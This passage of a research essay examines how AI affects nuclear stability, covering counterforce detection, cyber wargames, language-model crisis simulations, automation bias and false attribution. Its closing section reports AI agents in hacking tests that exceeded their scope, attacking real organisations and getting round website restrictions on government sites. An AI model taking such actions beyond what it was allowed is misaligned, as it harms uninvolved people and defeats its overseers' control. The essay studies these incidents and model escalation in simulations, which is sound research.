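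*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (pimpale) makes the most detailed case that AI could make a disarming strike possible. It argues that the necessary technologies are known but too expensive, and that AI could make them much cheaper to design and produce. A country with a large enough lead in AI might then be able to disarm a rival in the 2030s, after two to five years of preparation.

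Mobile missiles are more exposed to satellites. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, and AI can search their images for launchers. A forum essay called *AI and ISR* suggests that a moderate number of these satellites could almost continuously watch most of the areas where mobile missiles might operate. Acton wrote in 2020 that no practical group of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch a place constantly. Cheaper satellites may be weakening that objection. But after finding a launcher, an attacker would still need to keep following it and send new directions to the missile in flight, because a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres by the time a missile arrived half an hour later.

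Hacking offers another way to find launchers. An intruder in the enemy's command network might read the launchers' positions without needing satellites. The defender can guard against this by not recording exact positions or by planting false ones.

Submarines move more slowly but are much harder to see, because seawater blocks radar and most light. Pimpale considers sonar, satellite sensors and underwater drones as ways to find them. AI could help by picking out a submarine's faint trace from background noise, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor received. According to Pimpale, the United States could already track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s.

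Even very good detection may not make a disarming strike reliable. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8 per cent, rising to about 61 per cent if the chance for each launcher is 99 per cent. The online analysis *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore concludes that a disarming strike might be possible with a large technological lead, but not with enough certainty to justify the risk.

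The attacker would therefore need missile defences to stop whatever survived. Pimpale puts the current American defence at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each warhead, and their failures were independent, it would stop about 96 per cent of the warheads it engaged. The rate could be lower, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may also fool the other three. The United States would also run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and a single submarine can carry many more. Pimpale's solution includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. AI might design them quickly, but the country would still have to build, test and launch them in view of its rivals.

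Those rivals would have time to respond by digging tunnels, building decoys, keeping more submarines at sea or buying more missiles. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that China is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, and that Russia is developing underwater drones and other weapons to get around missile defences. Pimpale argues that a country with better AI would overcome such countermeasures faster than its rival could devise them. This is plausible for software, but less so for satellites and interceptors, because a decoy or tunnel may cost much less than the system needed to defeat it.

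A disarming strike is also harder to carry out in a crisis. Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and mobile launchers are in their garrisons. In a crisis, a country that fears attack can send both out of reach. F would then rise just as q did, although moving these forces could alarm the enemy.

A government that believes AI has made its submarines visible, even if it is mistaken, could keep more weapons on alert or allow junior commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. These precautions make retaliation more certain, but they also make an accident or an unauthorised launch more likely.

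### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to test how people behave when they can disable an enemy's nuclear command system, or when an enemy can disable theirs. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 players took part in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

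The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. The first had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. The second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The third was in both positions, and the fourth in neither. In the milder scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a disputed region. In the more severe one, which most of the teams also played, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

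No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. The results for the invasion were as follows.

| Team's position | Teams | Attacked the neighbour's nuclear command system | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon only | 24 | 82% | 21% |
| Had the weapon and was vulnerable | 26 | 92% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 23 | Over 30% of these two groups combined | None |
| Neither | 24 | Over 30% of these two groups combined | None |

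Teams in the last two groups had no such weapon, but many assumed they could attack the neighbour's command system. Schneider and colleagues took this as a sign of overconfidence in hacking.

Judging by the percentages, about eight teams used nuclear weapons, all among the 50 that had the cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance of that pattern would have been below 1 per cent. But the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance.

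The cyber weapon also encouraged attacks in other domains. In the invasion scenario, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, nineteen combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces, and only four planned to attack without it. Many players considered the cyberattack less escalatory than the alternatives, partly because it was covert, and then used it to enable bombing.

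These results support only part of the reasoning behind q > F/S. A weapon that blocks retaliation lowers F, and the teams that had it were more willing to use nuclear weapons. But many players whose own command systems were vulnerable said the weakness made them more cautious, even though it raises S and so should make them more willing to strike. This may be because some doubted that their own weapons would work, and a first strike that might fail also has a high F.

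Vulnerability was still dangerous because some teams responded to it by handing launch authority to lower-level commanders or planning to automate retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to launch nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had hit the country. An intrusion that the attacker thought was harmless could then start a nuclear war.

The game had no live opponent, and each team made only one set of decisions per scenario. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and few had held the kind of office they were playing. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon far better than a real one was likely to be. Acton thinks a real attack would at best be a "pause button", because nuclear powers have several command systems and could find ways to launch without computers. Vulnerable teams also learned about a weakness but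 did not see an attack in progress. The game is therefore better evidence about confidence in new capabilities than about the panic that a failing warning system might cause.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked nuclear-capable Russian forces in an operation called Spider Web, sending 117 drones against airfields across Russia. According to Wan, Ukraine had used AI to train the drones, which cost at most a few thousand dollars each and caused an estimated $7 billion in damage. The targets were long-range aircraft that Russia had used to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers put out of action could also carry nuclear weapons.

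Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response, and some military bloggers demanded one. Russian officials did neither, and no nuclear response followed. This is good evidence that damage to nuclear forces does not always start a nuclear war.

Ukraine's attack on the Russian bombers is weaker evidence about the dangers that Acton describes. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attack could not have been the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Ukraine reportedly did not tell Washington in advance, which gave Moscow less reason to suspect an American one. Russia also still had its missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines, which carry most of its strategic warheads. Neither q nor S can have risen much. If the United States had destroyed the same bombers during a war with Russia, Moscow would have had to consider whether its missiles would be attacked next.

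Ukraine had come closer to Acton's scenario in May 2024, when its drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Russia did not use nuclear weapons then either, but it still had other radars, and again the attacker had no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

Russia's published doctrine would have allowed a harsher response. Under the version adopted in November 2024, Moscow may consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attack on critical state or military sites disrupts Russia's ability to retaliate. Wan notes that the same revision covers aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed one, a description Moscow could easily have applied to Ukraine. Russia's restraint shows that the doctrine permits a nuclear response but does not require one.

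American policy is similar. Acton and colleagues point out that in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened a nuclear response to attacks, even non-nuclear ones, on the systems that warn of nuclear attack and control nuclear forces. In the 2022 review, it adopted the broader aim of deterring "all forms of strategic attack". North Korea goes further than either country, with a 2022 law that allows a nuclear strike before an expected attack on important strategic targets has begun.

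These threats can deter attackers only if they know which targets the threats cover, but governments keep secret many details of the satellites, radars and networks their nuclear forces use. China and Russia have revealed less than the United States, so an American officer choosing targets for a conventional war might pick a nuclear command system without knowing it.

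## AI advice and automated responses in a crisis

The officer who picks that target may be choosing from a list that software generated. Software may also have written the report on who attacked and why, and some systems can respond before anyone reads it.

### How AI changes the time for judgement

Suppose that within fifteen minutes a communications satellite stops responding, an air-defence network becomes extremely slow and a drone hits a radar station. Commanders need to know whether one enemy is behind all three events and what it will do next.

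AI can collect the reports, compare them and show commanders the most urgent ones first, which saves time because staff no longer have to read everything themselves. But the order and grouping also affect what commanders believe. If the software groups a report of a satellite malfunction with one of a real drone attack, commanders may conclude that a coordinated offensive has begun, and finding the mistake could take longer than they think they have.

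AI that ranks and recommends responses can replace hours of staff work, but those hours also give people a chance to object, for example if a proposed target also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. A recommendation that covers satellites, networks and air defences is especially hard to check because few officers understand all three.

Automated response systems leave no time for human judgement once an attack begins, so their designers have to decide in advance what should trigger a response. The risk is small if the software only disconnects an infected computer, but much greater if it attacks another country's network or satellite. The designers can't foresee every combination of events, and two such systems could attack each other several times before anyone on either side understood what was happening.

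How much time leaders have to decide depends on the enemy's AI as well as their own. Suppose an attack gives 30 minutes' warning and analysts need 12 minutes to confirm it, which leaves 18 minutes for a decision. If AI confirms the attack in 2 minutes, leaders have 28. But if the enemy also uses AI to attack faster and cuts the warning to 14 minutes, leaders have only 12, fewer than before either side had AI.

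*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI could detect a missile launch faster and give leaders time to question a false alarm. If AI also speeds up conventional war, leaders could fear losing before they can decide anything. They might then plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or let junior commanders launch them.

Armed forces may also use the time they save to fight faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Twenty people using it matched the performance of an American targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States strike thousands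 of targets in a short time. Commanders could have used some of the time saved to examine each target for longer, but they were under pressure to win the war.

### The first simulations with language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can summarise reports and recommend actions. Researchers have put them in charge of imaginary countries to find out what they would recommend.

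*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations over 14 turns, each representing a day. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled all eight nations. Every turn, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that included trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Some simulations began peacefully and others just after an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences, without mentioning that the world was simulated.

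After each simulation, the researchers sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score from them. The score allows simulations to be compared, but calculating it requires a judgement about how much worse an invasion is than a cyberattack. As Manzo pointed out, governments have no agreed scale for that either.

All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the simulation began peacefully. The escalation came in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. The simulated nations built up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes the results and notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old.

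### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which each side led a nuclear-armed state loosely modelled on a Cold War superpower. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself.

On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

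In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and strikes only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

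GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training models to be harmless had set a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

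The game's rules explain part of these results. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone, and a side that gained enough territory won. A side that showed restraint or made concessions therefore tended to lose. A real government that used a nuclear weapon might gain territory and still lose its allies or its capital. The results are stronger evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons when the rules reward it than that they would recommend doing so in a real crisis.

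### How much the answers depend on the question

Two studies from August 2026 show how much results can change with the task. One of them, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used multiple-choice questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied which country the decision-maker represented, shuffled the answers and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose to threaten their use between 8 and 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

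*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision at the end of a board game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

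GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Long game with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | One move in a game, with no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages measure different things, but that can't explain such a wide range. GPT-5.2 seems to have had no fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons that a single test could measure. A game's rules can also shift results for many models at once. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between models, all 18 matches under the early rules ended in nuclear victory, compared with 28 of 36 after the designers changed the rules.

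Small changes in instructions can also affect whether a model launches. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning comfortably and had no need to launch, yet it did so in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to do all the analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37 per cent. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned moral concerns and lost lives, neither of which was in the prompt. But four of the nine models launched almost every time in any language.

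Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. Three models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4 to 8 percentage points more often. Changing which country the decision-maker represented made a bigger difference. Averaged across models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. It also means that an American analyst who asked a model to predict North Korea's next move might get a more alarming answer than the situation justified.

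The models did not reliably give the same answer to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A minister advised to threaten nuclear war might have received milder advice by asking again.

The main list of answers also left out hacking and interference with satellites, so it had no option to replace an air strike with a cyberattack, as Trump did in 2019. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether models would move a conflict into another domain, or whether that would calm it. None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra or anything newer.

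### Comparing models with people

High rates of simulated nuclear use mean little unless we know what people would do in the same game. Payne's game had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, human teams without a special cyber weapon never used nuclear weapons, but its rules did not reward escalation the way Payne's did.

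Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was worded, and failed to reflect differences between opponents.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four training exercises, including a crisis over Taiwan. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, which is hardly better than chance. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Both models and students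 chose more severe actions as the crisis went on. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, which suggests that a reassuring explanation is a poor guide to how forceful the recommended action is.

The exercise casts doubt on using models to stand in for foreign leaders in crisis planning, although students aren't experts and a model isn't wrong just because it disagrees with them.

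Simulations can reveal advice that a government would not want from its software, and show how easily a change of wording alters it. They can't show how often real governments would escalate, because real leaders can consult allies or ask for more information, and they and their families may die if they get it wrong. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. To test that, researchers would have to give AI advice to some decision-makers but not others, then compare their decisions. The experiments above tested models on their own, and Jensen and colleagues list the effect on human decisions as a question for future work.

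### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. People may miss a danger because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Horowitz cites the American Patriot missile crews who trusted their system's identification of aircraft too much in 2003, which contributed to attacks on friendly forces.

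People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Requiring a human decision helps only if the human is likely to correct the machine's mistakes without adding worse ones.

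A more accurate system can make automation bias worse, because people check it less. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports this pattern among experts in aviation, medicine and nuclear work. Suppose an AI system makes 5 errors in every 100 reports and its operators catch 90 per cent of the errors, so that 0.5 get through. If a better system makes 1 error per 100 reports, but the operators have come to trust it and catch 30 per cent of errors, 0.7 get through and the operators are less prepared for them.

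Kahn and colleagues tested whether military training helps. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from brief glimpses. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries who had done the same task.

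The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told that testing was still under way. What the public were told about testing made little difference to how often they changed their answers. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched the adviser's reliability.

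Training in the use of AI may not be the reason. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Neither group faced wartime conditions, in which a wrong answer could kill people and several alarms might sound at once.

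### Horowitz on trust and reliability

Horowitz argues that the danger from AI depends on the gap between how well people think it works and how well it actually works. People often overrate a new system at first. Armed forces that do so may give it tasks it can't do safely, or take risks in a crisis because they think it has located the enemy's weapons. After accidents or disappointments, they may trust AI too little and, for example, ignore software that could have exposed a false warning. With experience, their trust may eventually match the technology's reliability.

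Nuclear early warning shows the danger of trusting automated systems too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on. An AI warning system would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones, so nobody could be sure how it would perform in a real attack.

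Horowitz doesn't think armed forces will rush to automate such systems. They test their equipment and want it to work, and leaders like to keep control over escalation. A little too much distrust might even be useful in missile warning, since it would encourage officers to check alerts. Horowitz expects the greatest danger when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that is still unreliable.

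States that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may be the most tempted to automate their response. A country with well-hidden submarines can wait while people examine a warning, but North Korea or Pakistan might feel safer with a faster automated response. AI that searches for submarines and mobile missiles could therefore push such countries to automate and to keep more weapons on alert.

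The hopeful part of the argument is that experience will teach officers how far they can rely on AI. This is plausible for software that armed forces use every day, such as target recognition, because its mistakes soon become visible, but less plausible for AI used in nuclear crises, which are rare and differ from one another. AI models also change every few months, and officers who have learned the weaknesses of one may know little about its replacement.

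### Automating a nuclear threat

Some governments might automate nuclear weapons to make their threats more believable. Under mutual assured destruction, carrying out a nuclear threat is suicidal, so the other side may assume that no leader would do it. Automation removes the leader's chance to back down.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most of them, the system looked for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to contact the Soviet General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to lower-ranking officers. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand for the same reason.

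Schwartz and Horowitz fear that a state could use automation for aggression as well. In a survey experiment, they asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

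A small increase in the credibility of a nuclear threat could be enough to make a country give in. If giving in would do the country harm B, and a nuclear attack would do it harm N, it does better to give in when it puts the chance of attack above B/N. With invented values of 10 for B and 1,000 for N, the threshold is 1 per cent. A country that puts the chance at 0.5 per cent when a person controls the weapons would resist, but it would give in if automation raised its estimate to 2 per cent.

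The survey told respondents that the threat was automated, but a real government would have to convince its enemy that nobody could switch the system off, and bluffing would be cheaper than building it. If the system were real, the inability to switch it off would make the threat credible but also make a false alarm more dangerous. Attacks in other domains add to that danger. If a cyberattack or a jammed satellite link cut off the General Staff during a conventional war, that would meet one of Perimeter's two conditions for passing on launch authority, and a faulty sensor could then meet the other.

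Horowitz's point about secure retaliation doesn't rule out this kind of automation. Russia has hundreds of missiles on submarines and trucks, but in the Estonian scenario it automates its threat to gain leverage, not because it fears losing those missiles. Leaders' reluctance to let a machine decide whether their country survives is probably the stronger obstacle.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see no rush towards automation in the United States. They say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues on some, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. The department is more interested in AI for office work, and for planning and intelligence analysis, both of which it used AI for in Iran. For now, then, AI is more likely to contribute to nuclear escalation through a conventional target list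 than through an automated launch, and pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons don't cover such lists.

### Human blind spots

Human control is only a partial safeguard because people have weaknesses of their own. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2018) cites the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead. Psychologists use the term psychic numbing for this failure of concern to grow in step with the number of victims. A leader comparing two nuclear options may therefore hardly feel the difference between one million deaths and ten million.

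In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) adds four biases, including overconfidence and the "illusion of validity", an unjustified faith in one's own judgement. McDermott considers them most dangerous in authoritarian leaders, who are less constrained by institutions and public opinion. A confident AI summary in which every report fits one explanation could strengthen both overconfidence and the illusion of validity.

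*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) recommends training and decision-support systems that account for the limits of human thinking. AI could help, for instance by listing innocent explanations for an alarm before anyone discusses retaliation. However, McDermott warns that models learn from human material and often magnify its biases. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, on the website Arithmetic of Compassion, summarises Slovic's bleaker view that deception by AI, combined with people's self-deception, may make nuclear war inevitable unless states abolish the weapons. Experiments with students or chatbots cannot test this forecast.

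A more modest proposal, which would be easier to test, is for software to show leaders the expected civilian deaths beside each option. Researchers could then measure whether people chose differently. The software's designers would have to choose the wording carefully, since Touchent found that even the language of a model's reasoning can determine whether the dead are mentioned.

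## Third parties, false blame and AI agents acting without orders

Even careful leaders may retaliate against the wrong country if someone has misled them about who attacked. AI could let more groups cause catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two states against each other. AI agents acting without orders might also cause it without anyone planning it.

### From the Cold War to Johnson's account

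The term "catalytic war" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts or speeds up a reaction but remains unchanged. A small nuclear power that tricked the United States and the Soviet Union into war was likewise supposed to escape unharmed. This was a weak point in the idea, because a nuclear war between the superpowers would have harmed almost everyone.

A third party may want to cause only a crisis. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) describes a state that provokes one so that a nuclear-armed patron will come to its aid in a wider dispute. South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons before giving them up around 1990, had a similar plan to reveal the weapons in an emergency to make Western powers step in.

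In a 2021 essay for the Modern War Institute, James Johnson points out that a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to cause alarm, since it could hack the satellites and radars that warn of a nuclear attack. Many analysts had dismissed the threat from third parties because terrorists were unlikely to get a nuclear weapon. Johnson thinks such hacking is probably beyond less sophisticated groups but expects AI to make it easier. AI could also help a third party spread false information to leaders who are already overloaded with information, and overloaded people tend to rely on fast, intuitive judgements.

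Johnson's expectation about hacking has partly come true. AI models can now break into well-defended test networks cheaply, but nobody has publicly shown that these models can get into an early-warning system.

A third party may cause escalation without meaning to. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) gives the example of an outsider that attacks a state's nuclear command network while posing as someone else. The state mistakes the attack for the start of a rival's first strike.

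### What a plot needs

A deliberate plot has to succeed at several steps, and AI helps with some much more than others.

| Step | How it can fail | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find two states that already fear each other | In calmer times the victim investigates before it acts | Small |
| Carry out an attack or forge evidence of one | Defences hold, or the forgery is crude | Makes success more likely |
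| Convince the victim's leaders that the threat is serious | Other sensors and sources don't confirm it | Could help either side |
| Make them blame the rival | The plotter leaves traces, or a spy learns the truth | Could help either side |
| Provoke retaliation before the truth comes out | Leaders wait, or respond mildly | Makes success more likely if AI speeds up decisions |
| Make the rival hit back | The rival explains itself, or absorbs the blow | Small |

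Suppose each of the six steps independently has a 50 per cent chance of success, so the whole plot works about 1.6 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance of carrying out the attack to 90 per cent, the plot's chance of success rises only to 2.8 per cent. But in an acute crisis, leaders are more likely to believe a threat, blame the rival and retaliate. If the crisis raises the chance of each of the other five steps to 80 per cent, the plot works 16 per cent of the time without AI and 29 per cent with it. On these invented numbers, relations between the two victims matter more than the plotter's tools.

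In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a false story of an Israeli nuclear threat with a public warning, but the story had no further effect once Israel denied it. Wan reports that cyber operations have triggered false missile alarms during the Russia-Ukraine war, and none led to a wider war. Both sides already had good reason to expect missiles, so a false alarm changed little.

### How states decide whom to blame

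Investigators start with evidence such as the intruder's malware, the addresses of the servers it used and the hours its operators worked. They compare this with earlier attacks, as the security company did when it linked the Viasat malware to Sandworm. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or what they have seen inside the suspect's networks. Analysts also consider who had a motive. Political leaders then decide whether to accuse anyone publicly, based partly on what they want from the accused. Taiwan, for example, named no culprit after the AI intrusion of July 2026.

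Attackers can forge technical clues to frame another country. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of its code resembled that of North Korean hackers. Security researchers showed within weeks that someone had faked the resemblance, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Russia was probably trying to hide its own role rather than start a war, and South Korea did not retaliate against the North.

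AI could make attempts to frame another party more convincing. Investigators look for a group's coding habits or mistakes in its English, and an AI model can remove these traits or imitate someone else's. If many groups use the same freely available model, their work may also start to look alike. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution as one way AI could undermine deterrence. An attacker that launched a nuclear missile could not expect to escape blame, because satellites detect launches and scientists can analyse the debris. A sophisticated cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon may leave no comparable evidence, and AI-made disinformation could obscure any evidence that does exist.

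AI can also help investigators by searching records of thousands of intrusions for a match. Companies that sell access to AI models also have a new kind of evidence, because they can see what customers ask for. Anthropic's report on the Chinese group that used Claude in 2025 drew on such evidence. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no such evidence, so the most careful attackers will probably avoid commercial models.

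Good evidence may persuade some governments and not others. Suppose clues point to a rival, and such clues would appear 90 per cent of the time if the rival were guilty and 60 per cent of the time if a third party had carried out the attack and planted them. A victim that was already 80 per cent sure of the rival's guilt becomes 86 per cent sure, while a neutral government that started at 20 per cent reaches only 27 per cent. Clues that a third party could easily have planted therefore do little to change what each government already believed. If AI improves forgery and raises the 60 per cent figure towards 90, the clues lose their value as evidence, but the victim remains at least 80 per cent sure.

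If the accused government is innocent, it may suspect that the victim wants a pretext for war. The victim often can't show its best evidence without revealing how it spies. Leaders may also sincerely deny an attack that a proxy or one of their own agencies carried out without telling them.

### False reports in the 2025 India–Pakistan conflict

In May 2025, AI-made disinformation reached the governments of India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, while they were at war. The fighting followed a terrorist attack that April near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India struck what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan, and false accounts of the fighting spread in both countries. According to Wan, mainstream outlets on both sides broadcast AI-generated claims of successful strikes and captured territory. The broadcasts gave these claims a wider audience and more authority than anonymous posts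 would have had.

General Anil Chauhan, the chief of India's defence staff, said the country's armed forces had to spend 15 per cent of their time on rebuttals, according to a Times of India headline that Wan cites. Chauhan called the conflict an example of the future of war.

Wan thinks the disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict and led to a nuclear confrontation, but doesn't identify any decision by either government that a false report changed. The fighting stopped after four days. The only established effect on the armed forces is lost time. Other effects may be unknown because governments rarely publish what their leaders believed from hour to hour.

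The content of the stories may have limited the damage. A government can ask its own commanders whether they have captured a town, so a false report of victory is more likely to fool the public than the cabinet. A false report that the enemy is secretly preparing nuclear weapons would be more dangerous, because leaders can't check it as easily. Wan also doesn't attribute the stories to an outside power. They are therefore weak evidence about catalytic plots, although an outsider could use the same news outlets.

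### AI agents that exceeded their orders

In 2026 AI agents entered real organisations' systems although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all from hacking tests. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of Claude's work and found no other case as serious.

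Researchers later altered one of the records to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. But Anthropic found that Claude had always been trying to solve the exercises, and had sometimes tried to stop. It had not worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further, milder cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions on real websites and submitting a sensitive form when it should not have. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

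In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). IANS also reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access during internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

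A government can run such an agent too. In a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards were off. If a foreign ministry had been among those affected, investigators might have correctly traced the intrusion to a British government body but wrongly concluded that Britain had ordered an attack. Investigators usually treat who ran an operation and whether the government ordered it as the same question, because human hackers who work for a government normally do what it wants.

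### How a foreign government might interpret an intrusion

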